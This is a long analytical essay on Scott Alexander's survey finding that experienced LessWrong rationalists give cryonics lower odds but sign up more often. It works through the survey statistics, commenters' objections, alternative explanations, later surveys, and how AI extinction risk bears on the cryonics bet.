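# Scott Alexander's survey finding that experienced rationalists doubt cryonics more but sign up for it more often

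## What did Scott Alexander compare, and what did he conclude?

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and its core texts are the Sequences, his long series of essays on evidence, bias and belief. Members of its community usually call themselves rationalists. They vote on one another's posts and comments, and the points they receive from these votes are called karma. In most years they also fill in a survey. The 2013 survey drew 1,636 responses and covered topics ranging from age and income to the existence of God.

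Two of the questions concern cryonics, the practice of preserving a person at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody has revived a person preserved this way, and mainstream scientists are skeptical that anyone will. In 2011, cryonics in the United States cost from $28,000 to $200,000, and customers often paid through life insurance.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, was one of the site's most popular contributors and posted there as Yvain. In January 2014 he published *Rationalists Are Less Credulous But Better At Taking Ideas Seriously*, a short post comparing new and long-standing members on how likely they thought cryonics was to work and whether they had signed up for it. The long-standing members gave cryonics a lower chance of working, but some of them had signed up, while none of the new members had.

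### The argument he was answering

Alexander wanted to rebut an argument he described as common. The argument is that cryonics is unlikely to work, but trained rationalists sign up for it far more often than other people do, so they must be pretty gullible and are exaggerating when they claim to be good at evaluating evidence.

He left both premises alone, and the second is hard to dispute. In the 2013 survey 66 people, or 4% of respondents, said that they had signed up. The 2016 survey had 47 people who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, out of about 2,500 in the whole world. That is around 50,000 times the expected number, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. (The multiple is so large because the baseline is minute: 2,500 people is about one in three million.)

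Alexander disputed the inference that signing up for cryonics shows that rationalists are gullible. That inference assumes they sign up because LessWrong has persuaded them that cryonics will work. If so, the people with the most exposure to LessWrong should be the most confident in cryonics, and he had the data to check.

### The two groups

Alexander made a cross-sectional comparison of newcomers and experienced members of the community, surveying different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time. The newcomers, whom he called "proto-rationalists", had spent less than six months in the community and had zero karma, which usually means that they had never posted a comment. The experienced members, whom he called "experienced rationalists", had spent over two years there and had more than 1,000 karma, which usually takes a lot of well-received writing.

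The 93 newcomers had spent an average of 1.3 months in the community, and only 20 had read at least a quarter of the Sequences. The 134 experienced members averaged 4.5 years, and two-thirds had read nearly all of the Sequences. Some readers objected to calling people "rationalists" when they had merely collected karma. Alexander replied in the comments that he meant people exposed to rationalist ideas, whether or not they reasoned well, and that he had no better word.

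Each respondent estimated the probability that an average person cryonically frozen today will one day return to life, assuming no global catastrophe destroys civilization first. That is the 2014 wording, which appears in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who pooled five of the surveys for *LessWrong and cryonics*, believed that the question had stayed the same from year to year. Respondents also answered a separate question about their own plans, with options ranging from not wanting to sign up, through still considering it and wanting to but not having gotten around to it, to having signed up.

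### What they answered

The table sets Alexander's two groups beside the figures for the survey as a whole.

| | Newcomers | All respondents | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 93 | 1,636 | 134 |
| Average time in the community | 1.3 months | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Mean stated probability | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Signed up | 0% | 4% | 13% |
| Do not want to sign up | 48% | 25% | 25% |

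Alexander reported the difference in belief as marginally significant (p < 0.1), which means that if the groups did not really differ, chance would still produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. Researchers usually want that figure to be at most one in twenty. The evidence for the difference in sign-ups is much stronger, even though 13% of 134 experienced members is only about 17 people. If those 17 sign-ups had been distributed at random among the 227 people in the two groups, the odds against all of them going to experienced members would be more than 10,000 to one.

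Alexander did not discuss the middle column, which shows that newcomers' belief in cryonics is similar to that of the survey as a whole, while experienced members' belief differs. For outright rejection of cryonics, the experienced members match the survey as a whole and the newcomers differ. These two differences may therefore not come from one gradual change in people as they spend time on the site. The figures are also group averages, which can mislead about individuals.

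Alexander himself called marginal significance "a copout" and relied on a second year of data. According to *LessWrong and cryonics*, he first noticed the pattern in December 2012, when none of that year's newcomers had signed up but about a sixth of the experienced members had. Under the same definitions, the 2012 newcomers gave cryonics a 15% chance and the experienced members gave it 12%. He wrote this up on his blog, then moved the article to LessWrong after the 2013 survey showed the same pattern.

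Finding the pattern in both 2012 and 2013 strengthens the result, though less than two separate studies would. The 2013 newcomers had been in the community for under six months, so they could not have belonged to it a year earlier. But many of the experienced members probably took both surveys, since regulars tended to come back. About 75% of the 2012 respondents who had posted in the site's main section had also taken the survey in 2011. The 2012 gap in belief was also only three points, and Alexander found no correlation between time in the community and belief in cryonics across that whole survey.

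He concluded from these figures that rationalist training "probably makes you less likely to believe cryonics will work." This is a causal claim, and a survey of different people at one point in time can't establish it. He was more careful in the comments, where he compared the case to a finding that people who spend more time at church are more likely to believe in Jesus. One explanation is that churchgoing produces the belief. He wrote that this is reasonable to suppose but unproven, and that he was claiming only the same about LessWrong's effect on belief in cryonics.

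The gullibility argument compares rationalists with the general public, but Alexander compared two groups of LessWrong readers. "Less credulous than who?" one commenter asked, pointing out that both groups were far more credulous about cryonics than neurobiology experts. Another thought that even 15% was surprisingly high, and that the numbers weakly supported the view that rationalists are gullible and experienced ones somewhat less so. That seems fair. The data count against the idea that reading LessWrong makes people steadily more confident in cryonics, but they can't show that 15% is a sensible estimate.

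### The lottery

Alexander argued that experienced members sign up more often, despite being less confident in cryonics, because they treat their beliefs differently. Newcomers form a belief, play with it in their heads, and then do what they were going to do anyway, which is usually what everyone else does. Experienced members form a belief, look at its consequences, and act to get what they want. He called the experienced members' approach "taking ideas seriously", a phrase that another LessWrong user, Will Newsome, had defined in 2010.

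To illustrate it he imagined a lottery that an incompetent official has set up badly. There are only ten tickets, each costs $1, and the jackpot is $1 million. One ticket therefore has a 10% chance of winning, and its expected gain (the average result over many plays, minus the price) is

0.10 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $99,999.

Alexander imagines two characters, Goofus and Gallant, who hear about the lottery. Their names come from the children's magazine *Highlights*, where Goofus does everything wrong and Gallant sets a good example. Goofus does the sum, finds it mathematically curious, and moves on, because he thinks everyone knows that playing the lottery is for stupid people. Gallant does the same sum and buys all ten tickets.

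Alexander then makes the story fit the survey by supposing that Goofus wrongly believes there are only five tickets. Goofus now thinks each ticket has a 20% chance of winning, so he is more optimistic than Gallant, who knows the true figure is 10%. But Gallant is still the one who plays, so an observer who judged their confidence by their behavior would wrongly conclude that he was the more optimistic of the two. Alexander thinks people who argue that rationalists are gullible make the same mistake.

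The lottery analogy is weak in two ways. First, Gallant buys every ticket, so he is certain to collect $1 million for his $10, while a person dies only once and, on the 15% estimate, has an 85% chance of getting nothing for the money. Having Gallant buy a single ticket would fix this, because he would probably lose his dollar but would still be making a very good bet. The second problem, which has no similar fix, is that the lottery odds come from counting tickets, while a stated probability for cryonics is a guess about technology that doesn't exist.

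A reader asked for a real case with the same structure. Replying as Yvain, Alexander mentioned Voltaire, who with some friends beat a badly designed French lottery, and people who bought Bitcoin when it cost a fraction of a cent. He admitted that one-off successes like these are easy to cherry-pick. For a repeatable example, he gave index funds, which track the whole market and, he argued, usually do better than picking stocks. He wrote that most people know the reasons for this but don't believe them.

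One commenter doubted that most people know the reasons at all, in which case their problem is ignorance. Another saw a tension between praising the Bitcoin buyer, who beat the market, and praising the index investor, who has given up trying to beat it. Alexander conceded that none of his examples, except possibly index funds, was as purely mathematical as the lottery.

### Probability, value and cost

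The rule behind the story is a simple one. Let *p* be the chance that cryonics works for a given person, *V* the value that this person places on being revived, and *C* the cost of signing up, including the paperwork and any embarrassment as well as the money. Signing up is worth it when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Belief is only one of the three terms. The newcomers' 21% is 1.4 times the experienced members' 15%, so raising *V* by a factor of 1.4, or cutting *C* by a little under 30%, would cancel the difference in belief.

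Assuming the entire cost is $28,000, the lowest of the 2011 prices, someone who gives cryonics a 21% chance of working should sign up if revival is worth more than about $133,000 to them. For someone who gives it a 15% chance, the threshold is about $187,000. A person who would pay a million dollars for a second life should sign up at either probability, and a person who finds the prospect unappealing should not. Moving from 21% to 15% therefore changes the decision only for people who value revival between those two amounts, and there are probably few of them.

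(The *p* in the rule is not quite the stated probability, either. The survey question leaves out global catastrophes, and it concerns an average person frozen today, not the respondent, who may die decades from now in better or worse circumstances. Corrections of this kind could easily be as large as the gap between the groups.)

So a group can believe less and act more without paradox. But the same arithmetic is a problem for Alexander's explanation. He treated revival as "surely an outcome as desirable as any lottery jackpot", which amounts to assuming that *V* is enormous for everyone. Under that assumption, a newcomer who says 21% and does nothing is behaving like Goofus. Without it, the newcomer may simply not want what cryonics offers. One commenter who met the definition of a newcomer saw no reason that cryonics couldn't work eventually, but had no interest in it and had yet to hear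 a compelling argument that a hyper-long life is a better one. This commenter had thought through the consequences of the belief and reached a different answer. The survey recorded *p* and the final decision, but Alexander's comparison has no measure of *V* or *C* for either group.

Alexander wrote that taking ideas seriously isn't always smart, since someone who tends to fall for false proofs that 1 = 2 is better off not acting on them. He said he was neither attacking nor defending giving cryonics a non-negligible chance. He attributed the difference in sign-ups to a general habit of thought, and treated whether that habit is good as a separate question from whether cryonics works. At the time, he considered it perfectly reasonable not to want cryonics, and he mentioned in the comments that he hadn't signed up himself. A commenter has since noted that Alexander no longer endorses the post.

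## Do the figures show that doubters sign up?

Alexander's findings about belief and sign-ups both describe groups. A group can contain many doubters and a fair number of people who have signed up, even if none of the doubters is among them.

### How solid is each gap?

On average, newcomers gave cryonics a 21% chance of working and experienced rationalists gave it 15%. This difference reached only p < 0.1, partly because answers varied widely. Across the whole 2013 survey, the mean was 23% but the median (the middle answer) was only 10%. A quarter of respondents said 2% or less and another quarter said 33% or more, so a few very confident people can move the mean a long way. If just seven of the 93 newcomers had answered 10% instead of 90%, the newcomers' mean would have fallen by six points, eliminating the gap.

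The site-wide averages complicate the comparison further. Alexander's *2012 Survey Results* gives a mean of 18.5% for all respondents, higher than both the newcomers' 15% and the experienced members' 12%. The overall mean was also higher than either group's in 2013. So in both years, the people who were neither new nor experienced by Alexander's definitions were the most confident on average.

In 2013 the remaining 1,270 or so respondents averaged about 24%, nine points above the experienced members. The groups are large enough that sampling error should be only about two points, so it seems fairly safe to say that experienced members were less confident in cryonics than the rest of the site. It is far less certain that they were less confident than newcomers. Alexander needed that comparison because the newcomers stand in for people who haven't had the training.

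The gap in sign-ups is another matter. To see why chance is such a poor explanation for it, put all 227 people in a hat and draw 17 names, one for each sign-up. The chance that the first name belongs to an experienced member is 134/227, the chance that the second does too is 133/226, and so on. The chance that all 17 do is

134/227 × 133/226 × … × 118/211 ≈ 1/12,000.

This assumes that everyone in both groups answered the question. About 4% of all survey respondents skipped it, but a few missing answers would not change the conclusion.

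Some newcomers may sign up, even though none of these 93 did. If their true rate were 3%, which is still far below 13%, a group of this size would contain no sign-ups about one time in seventeen.

### Mitchell Porter's objection

Mitchell Porter, a commenter, asked for the average stated probability among experienced members who have signed up and among those who haven't. These figures can't be worked out from Alexander's averages. *LessWrong and cryonics* raises the possibility that the experienced members consist of some optimists who all sign up and many pessimists who never do. The pessimists would then lower the average while the optimists accounted for all the sign-ups, and nobody would be signing up for something they thought unlikely to work.

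Another commenter did the recount with data from the 1,480 respondents who had agreed to publication, counting everyone who had at least 1,000 karma and had answered both cryonics questions. The commenter didn't apply Alexander's condition of two years in the community, but thought most of these people would meet it. The 123 members counted have a combined mean of 14.2%, close to Alexander's 15%, so the two groups are probably much the same.

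| Members with at least 1,000 karma | Number | Mean stated probability | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 18 | 26.6% | 7% | 21.5% | 33% |
| Not signed up, total | 105 | 12.1% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Willing but not signed up | 29 | 32.1% | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| Still considering it | 44 | 7.0% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Do not want to sign up | 32 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 1% | 1% |

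On average, the experienced members who had signed up were more than twice as confident as those who hadn't, and more confident than the newcomers. Porter concluded that the greater skepticism and the higher sign-up rate in Alexander's headline come from different groups of experienced members.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between groups reverses inside them. If you compare newcomers with experienced members, the group with less belief has more sign-ups. If you look only at experienced members, the people with more belief are the ones who sign up. Both statements are true, because the experienced members' average depends mostly on the 105 people who haven't signed up:

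(18 × 26.6% + 105 × 12.1%) ÷ 123 ≈ 14.2%.

Even if all 18 had answered 50%, the group's mean would still have been under 18%, lower than the newcomers' 21%. So we can infer very little from the low average about the people who signed up.

The bottom three rows of the table look somewhat suspicious. The recount also gave standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their mean, and two of these rows have tiny ones: 0.7 points for the members who don't want to sign up and 2.6 for those still considering it. This means that none of the 32 refusers can have answered above 5%, and none of the 44 undecided members above 25%. Yet in the 2011 survey, 18% of the people considering cryonics gave it a better than even chance. Experienced members' wishes may really follow their beliefs this closely, but accidentally sorting the probability column of a spreadsheet without the status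 column would produce much the same pattern. Such a mistake among the 105 would affect only the three subgroups, not the comparison with the 18.

The order of the groups, at least, looks right. *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* reports that in the 2023 survey, the median estimate was again highest among people who wanted cryonics but were putting it off, at 30%, compared with 17.5% among those who had signed up.

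### Does the objection succeed?

The typical experienced member who signed up for cryonics was not unusually doubtful by the site's standards. The headline "Experienced rationalists doubt cryonics more but sign up for it more often" is therefore misleading, because it sounds as if it describes individuals.

But the recount also rules out the extreme version of Porter's story, in which only optimists sign up. A quarter of the 18 gave cryonics a 7% chance or less, which is at most a third of the newcomers' average. That is only four or five people, but they match Alexander's description, since they think cryonics will very probably fail and have arranged it anyway. With 18 people and such scattered answers, the mean of 26.6% could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the recount can't establish that members who sign up are more confident than newcomers, either.

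Someone who replied to Porter read Alexander as saying that some newcomers give cryonics a high chance of working and still don't sign up, which is a failure to act on their beliefs. On that reading, we also need the same breakdown for newcomers that we have for experienced members.

The decisive comparison is between newcomers and experienced members who give the same probability that cryonics will work. If people at 20% sign up equally often whether they are new or experienced, belief explains the sign-ups and the two groups act on their beliefs in the same way. If experienced members at 20% sign up much more often, something besides belief separates them from newcomers, whatever the group averages are.

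Nobody in the exchange published this comparison, but the available figures are enough for a rough version. Among experienced members, about 13 of the 18 who had signed up gave cryonics at least a 7% chance. The quartiles in the table imply that between 27 and 52 of the 105 who hadn't signed up also gave it at least 7%. So between a fifth and a third of the experienced members who gave it at least 7% had signed up.

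Nobody published the spread of the newcomers' answers, but their mean was close to the whole survey's, and half of all respondents answered 10% or more. If the newcomers were similar, about 46 of them answered 10% or more. At the experienced members' lowest possible sign-up rate, one in five, about nine of those 46 would have signed up, but none had.

The estimate of nine is crude, but it is far enough from zero that precision doesn't matter. Porter's objection explains how the experienced group can have a low average and many sign-ups, but not why no newcomers with ordinary levels of belief had signed up. On this evidence, experienced members are more likely than newcomers to sign up at a given level of belief. The reason could be a habit of thought, but it could also be age, money, or having had more time to do the paperwork.

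The recount found, though, that 29 experienced members wanted cryonics but hadn't signed up, while 18 had. Some of the 29 lived where no provider operates, and the rest had not gotten around to it. By Alexander's standard, these 29 fail to take the idea seriously. The commenter who asked for the newcomers' breakdown noticed how high this group's estimates were, and another wondered whether procrastinators inflate their estimates to push themselves into acting.

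Even so, experienced members follow through more often than most. Of the 47 who had signed up or wanted to, 38% had signed up, compared with 66 out of 450, or 15%, in the 2013 survey as a whole. This comparison leaves out everyone who doesn't want to be revived or hasn't decided, so it comes closer to measuring action than the raw sign-up rate does.

### Gwern Branwen's pooled surveys

Gwern Branwen tried to improve on the analysis by using individual answers instead of group averages. *LessWrong and cryonics* combines 3,920 responses from the surveys of 2009 and 2011 through 2014. Only about 2,500 of these (64%) include the three variables needed here: karma, stated probability and cryonics status. The analysis ranks the survey's answers about status from a flat refusal to having signed up.

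The correlations among the three are as follows. A correlation of 1 would mean that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stated probability and cryonics status | 0.27 |
| Karma and cryonics status | 0.06 |
| Karma and stated probability | −0.04 |

In line with Alexander's pattern, people with more karma are slightly less confident in cryonics and slightly closer to signing up. But both correlations are tiny, and chance alone would produce one as large as the negative one about one time in 25. Belief in cryonics predicts sign-up status much better than karma does, but still accounts for under 8% of the variation.

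Gwern suspected that the raw scales obscured a pattern. Karma had a median of 0 and a maximum of 15,000, so a handful of prolific posters dominate any correlation with it. On a percentage scale, 0.1% and 0.001% look almost identical. Gwern therefore took the logarithm of karma and converted each probability *p* to a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, 50% becomes 0 and 12% becomes about −2.

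Gwern plotted respondents' answers against their karma and found that low-karma respondents gave answers all over the scale, while high-karma respondents appeared to converge on "~2.5 or 12%". Gwern took this as evidence against the two-camp explanation, because if high-karma members were a mixture of firm optimists and firm pessimists, their answers should be spread out.

I would not rest much on this plot.

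The code replaces answers of 100% with exp(10), which is about 22,000, when it should use a number just below 1. The logit of 22,000 is undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number, so the most confident respondents drop out. Answers of 0% become roughly one in 485 million, which is arbitrary and stretches the funnel's wide end. High-karma members are also scarce, and a small cloud of points tends to look narrower than a large one. The point of convergence is unclear too, because 2.5 on the logit scale is 92%, −2.5 is about 8%, and 12% is −2. Gwern was also cautious about the plot and could not tell from it whether belief predicts status among high-karma members.

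The better idea in the analysis is a contest between two models. In both, karma influences stated probability and stated probability influences status. They differ in whether karma also has an influence of its own:

- Belief only: status = *b* × probability
- Belief and karma: status = *b* × probability + *c* × karma

If *c* is zero, experienced members act on their beliefs the same way everyone else does. If *c* is positive, as it must be for Alexander's explanation to hold, they are closer to signing up than other people who state the same probability. *LessWrong and cryonics* contains code for fitting both models but no results.

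The three published correlations are enough for a rough answer, however. The correlation between karma and status, holding stated probability fixed, is

(0.059 + 0.041 × 0.274) ÷ √((1 − 0.041²) × (1 − 0.274²)) ≈ 0.073.

This is slightly higher than the original 0.06, and with about 2,500 people, chance would produce a value this large less than one time in a thousand. So the second model is probably right, and *c* is positive. But *c* is very small, because karma explains about half a percent of the variation in status that belief doesn't explain.

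That figure may understate the difference between newcomers and experienced members. The calculation uses raw karma, which is skewed, and most of the variation in status is between kinds of "no". Gwern also dropped people from the 2012, 2013 and 2014 surveys if they said they had taken an earlier one. This avoids counting anyone twice but removes many regulars. Mean karma in the pooled data is 192, compared with 504 in the full 2013 survey, and three-quarters of the respondents who reported their karma had 43 points or fewer.

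## What else could explain the difference, and do other surveys show it?

Alexander attributed the extra sign-ups among experienced members to a habit of thought. He conceded, through a comparison with churchgoing, that the survey can't prove this, and his readers offered other explanations. The published figures are enough to test some of them.

### Time, age and money

The simplest explanation is that newcomers hadn't had time to sign up. Even enthusiasts are slow to do so. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* summarizes a survey of 244 people, largely from online cryonics communities. Only about 55% had fully signed up. The society, an advocacy group, suspects that paperwork and procrastination held back many of the others.

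The 93 newcomers had spent an average of 1.3 months in the community, or about ten years combined. The 134 experienced members had spent about 600 years combined, and roughly 17 of them had signed up, or one for every 35 years of membership. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 sign-ups in ten years. Even if all 17 had signed up within two years of arriving, we would expect only 0.6 sign-ups among the newcomers.

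So zero sign-ups is the most likely result even if newcomers are exactly like experienced members were at the same stage. This greatly weakens the earlier estimate that about nine newcomers should have signed up, given their beliefs.

The other 1,400 or so respondents are a better baseline. They had been in the community for an average of 2.6 years, and about 49 of them had signed up, or one for every 75 years of combined membership. Experienced members therefore signed up about twice as fast as everyone else, which time alone doesn't explain. This calculation assumes that nobody had signed up before finding the site, though some people probably had. A lack of time also doesn't explain why newcomers were about twice as likely as experienced members to reject cryonics outright, since people can want to sign up before they've done the paperwork.

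Age could explain both halves of Alexander's finding. Older people tend to have more money and are closer to needing cryonics, but they are also less optimistic about it. In the 2014 survey, which had 1,503 responses, the Brain Preservation Foundation found that people over the median age of 26 gave cryonics a median chance of 7% and a mean of 18%, compared with 12% and 27% for younger people. One reader asked whether Alexander had checked for an age difference between his groups, but he published no ages for them.

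The correlation between age and stated probability in 2014 was −0.16. To turn this into points per year we need to know how widely ages and answers vary, and the 2023 survey gives standard deviations of about 9 years and 27 points. Using those,

−0.16 × 27 ÷ 9 ≈ −0.5 points per year.

The experienced members had been on the site four and a half years longer than the newcomers. If they were also four and a half years older, age would account for about two points of the six-point gap in 2013 and most of the three-point gap in 2012. To explain the whole 2013 gap, they would need to be about twelve years older, which seems like a lot for a site whose users were mostly young.

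The evidence on income is weaker and points the other way. The Brain Preservation Foundation scored interest in cryonics from 0 to 5 in the 2016 survey and found that people with higher incomes were slightly less interested. The correlation was −0.13 when it ranked people by income and close to zero when it used the dollar amounts. This suggests that money doesn't make people want cryonics, but it could still determine which of those who want it pay for it. The scale is a poor test of that because most of its scores stand for different kinds of "no".

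### Who arrives and who stays

A commenter thought the post's conclusion about training was too strong. Perhaps people with certain personalities doubt cryonics, act on their ideas, and stay on LessWrong, while others forget the site after a few months. The experienced members would then have been unusual from the start. Alexander's data can't rule this out. Doing so would take a survey that followed the same newcomers for several years and compared those who stayed with those who left.

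The selection could also be more direct, if people already interested in cryonics were more likely to join LessWrong and stay. They had good reason to, since Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, whose blog *Overcoming Bias* was LessWrong's predecessor, both publicly advocate it. The survey didn't ask whether respondents signed up for cryonics before or after finding the site, so some of the 17 may have decided without any influence from LessWrong.

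*LessWrong and cryonics* suggests a related explanation, that early and later members were different kinds of people. Early members may have been committed transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, and many may have had a background in science or statistics. These traits could make them both more eager to sign up and less optimistic that cryonics would work. Later members often came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel, and may have been closer to the general public. If so, the 2013 newcomers would not come to resemble that year's experienced members by staying longer.

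### Training or conformity?

Alexander described experienced members as acting on their beliefs and newcomers as doing what everyone else does. One reader replied that experienced members may be doing the same as newcomers, but "they just consider a different group of people their community." Another suspected that living or spending time in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists live, makes people both more experienced and more willing to pay for cryonics.

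This explanation fits the data well. Having friends who have signed up makes cryonics less embarrassing and the paperwork less daunting, so people become more likely to sign up without becoming more confident that cryonics works. If this is right, people who see other members in person should sign up more often than people who have read just as much at home. The 2013 survey included questions about meetups and the Sequences, so someone could check this, but Alexander did not report that breakdown.

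A blunter commenter thought that people sign up because LessWrong promotes cryonics. Someone replied that this explains the sign-ups, but not how the same community could also convince people that cryonics is unlikely to work. That is a good objection to the idea that LessWrong persuades its readers of cryonics' merits, since persuasion should raise their confidence. It is a weaker objection to social influence, which can change what people do without changing what they believe.

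The community might also change what people want. Alexander wrote that if veterans are more "anti-deathist" than newcomers, meaning more opposed to death and keener on a very long life, this "would also explain the data and should probably be tested on the next survey". He still thought his main point would survive, because more sign-ups wouldn't imply more credulity. That's true, but he would have to give up the claim that experienced members are better at acting on their beliefs, since they might instead be acting on a stronger desire to live.

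Experienced members thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did, yet half as many ruled it out, which supports this explanation. One newcomer thought that if the site had a dogma, it was less that cryonics is possible than that indefinite life extension is good. There is also some evidence that people involved in cryonics have unusual preferences. In the survey that the Cryonics Society summarized, many respondents said they cared almost as much about whoever they might be in a few centuries as about their present selves.

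Alexander measured training by time on the site and karma. One critic called this "an incredibly bad definition of a rationalist" and said it picks out people who fit into the LessWrong mainstream. Another pointed out that users give karma to whatever they want more of. Users had also given karma for volunteer work and for filling out the survey, and some had lost it to mass downvoting over their political views. *LessWrong and cryonics* adds that high karma may reflect wasted time as much as contributions.

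A defender replied that "rationalist" here means a member of a group with a particular method, and that time and karma reasonably measure exposure to that method. I think the defender is right about exposure, since most of the experienced members had read the Sequences. But people who get a lot of exposure to the essays also get a lot of exposure to other members, so time and karma can't separate learning to reason from learning to fit in.

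The same defender wanted to see figures for alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Attendance would measure training more directly, though people choose whether to attend. But only 18 people in the 2024 survey had been to a full workshop, which is too few for a reliable comparison, since at that year's overall sign-up rate only one of them would have signed up for cryonics.

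### Did newcomers mean what they said?

The newcomers' 21% may also misrepresent what they believed. One reader suggested that newcomers are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, and that people who won't bet on a claim probably believe it less than they say. A new user said they didn't really understand percentages and wouldn't know how to assign one to cryonics.

Careless answers raise the average when people's considered estimates are low. Someone whose considered estimate is 5% can guess at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so a group that guesses wildly will have a higher average than a group with the same views that answers carefully. Experienced rationalists could therefore give lower estimates because they have more practice with probabilities, without finding cryonics any less promising.

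The 2011 survey fits this. A commenter who analyzed it found that people with strong ties to the community were less likely than others to give cryonics more than a 50% chance, but just as likely to give it under 10%. The commenter suggested that these people were less carried away by enthusiasm or knew more about the subject, but making fewer wild guesses would produce the same result.

It isn't clear that long-standing members are much better with probabilities, though. In the 2023 survey, 80 people answered a full set of forecasting questions, such as whether the Dow Jones index would rise. The organizer later graded their answers using Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The 39 people who had been in the community for over five years averaged 0.202, and the other 41 averaged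 about 0.224. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

### What the other surveys found

The 2011 analysis comes closest to another replication of Alexander's result. People with strong ties to the community gave fewer high estimates of cryonics' chances, yet were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. A reader suggested possible explanations that cover much of the later debate, including a fluke, greater rationality, greater age and income, less procrastination, and more willingness to take long shots.

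Most of the other published results relate belief to sign-up status across everyone who answered, rather than comparing newcomers with experienced members. The table gives these figures for 2011, when 795 people answered both questions, and for 2023, when the survey had 558 responses. The 2023 medians come from *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics*.

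| Cryonics status | Mean, 2011 | Answered under 10%, 2011 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 21% | 39% | 17.5% |
| Willing but not signed up | not an option | not an option | 30% |
| Considering it | 27% | 38% | 10% |
| Not planning to or not interested | 14% | 60% | 5% |
| Everyone | 22% | 47% | 10% |

In 2011, people who had signed up for cryonics were no more confident in it on average than everyone else. Of the 36 who answered, about 14 (39%) gave it less than a 10% chance, compared with 47% of everyone else. In a group that small, the difference amounts to three people. So doubters do sign up, and in 2011 they weren't especially rare among those who had.

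In the 2016 survey of 2,565 respondents, the Brain Preservation Foundation found that people who had signed up for cryonics or were considering it gave it a higher probability of working than the rest did. The foundation noted that this contradicted an earlier, counterintuitive finding.

In both 2011 and 2023, the most confident group was people who were interested in cryonics but hadn't signed up. One commenter suggested that people research cryonics before or after signing up and learn that it isn't likely to work. Another distrusted this explanation as hindsight, because the natural prediction would have been that people who think more about cryonics become more confident and sign up more. The surveys can't settle this because they don't record what people believed before they signed up.

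Later surveys also provide a rough test of how time in the community affects people, because the average respondent in 2023 had been in it more than twice as long as the average respondent in 2013.

| | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,636 | 558 | 279 |
| Average years in the community | 2.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Mean stated probability | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Signed up | 4% | 5% | 5% |
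| Signed up, as a share of those signed up or willing | 15% | 14% | 16% |

Both figures barely changed, though they should have moved if each extra year made people doubt cryonics more and sign up more. The cohort explanation also fits poorly, because the sign-up rate should have fallen as Harry Potter readers replaced the early transhumanists. By 2023 the novel had brought in 28.5% of respondents, while only 8% had been around since the *Overcoming Bias* days.

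But Alexander's experienced members also needed more than 1,000 karma, and there were never many of them. They made up 8% of respondents in 2013, and about 15% of those who reported their karma in 2024 had that much. If 13% of such people sign up and 3.5% of everyone else does, as in 2013, the 2024 total should be

0.15 × 13% + 0.85 × 3.5% ≈ 5%,

which is what the survey found. So the later figures count against a steady effect of time, but they are compatible with something particular to heavy contributors. That could be training, conformity, or whatever made them heavy contributors in the first place. Repeating Alexander's comparison on the 2023 data would help, because by then many of the Harry Potter readers had become veterans themselves.

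These surveys still compare LessWrong readers with one another, so they can't be used to answer the commenter's question, "Less credulous than who?" The 2016 breakdown by profession is the closest thing to an expert check. People who worked in biology and neuroscience were less interested in cryonics, and people who worked with computers were more interested. Interest isn't the same as belief, but it is a little worrying that the people who knew the most about brains were less enthusiastic.

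### Does AI make cryonics a worse bet?

Since 2013, many people on LessWrong have come to expect powerful AI soon and to fear that it will kill everyone. In early 2025, LessWrong user Martin Randall asked in *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* whether rationalists had changed their views on cryonics as a result. (A cached thought is a conclusion that someone repeats without rethinking it.) In 2010 Yudkowsky had written that parents who can afford to sign up their children and don't are lousy parents. He later became more pessimistic about AI and quieter about cryonics. Randall expected sign-ups to become rarer and some people to change their minds publicly, but hadn't seen this happen.

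The case for updating is easy to state. Let *d* be the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the frozen along with everyone else. The rule for signing up then becomes

(1 − *d*) × *p* × *V* > *C*.

With *d* at 40%, someone who gives cryonics a 20% chance if there is no catastrophe should act as if the chance were 12%.

Good outcomes from AI also weaken the case for cryonics. One commenter had a script that calculated its costs and benefits, assuming a 5% chance of revival and a life of about 4,000 years afterwards. When the commenter assumed that medicine would outpace aging by 2030, signing up became a bad deal at every age, presumably because most people would live to see the cure and never need freezing.

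Others thought short AI timelines could strengthen the case for cryonics. Society has to stay stable enough to keep a person frozen until revival is possible, and less can go wrong if AI makes revival possible sooner. This argument is strongest for someone who is about to die, and much weaker for a healthy 30-year-old who expects the outcome of AI to be settled within ten years.

The cost may also fall. In *Annabelle's Shortform*, a later thread that was online by October 2025, Annabelle asked how cryonics makes sense when the risk of extinction is high, and worried that a hostile AI might revive frozen people. A member of Alcor, an American cryonics provider, agreed that a higher risk of extinction makes cryonics a worse deal, but doubted that such an AI would find frozen people more useful than living ones. Another reply compared signing up to going to college, since both are useful only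 if life goes on, but skipping them doesn't help if it doesn't.

This reply amounts to multiplying *C* in the rule by (1 − *d*) as well, so the risk of extinction cancels out. That works if the money would otherwise be saved for a retirement that extinction would prevent, but not if it would pay for a vacation now, as someone pointed out in Randall's thread. Most people's money is probably somewhere in between, so the risk of extinction should make cryonics less attractive, but by less than the first calculation implies.

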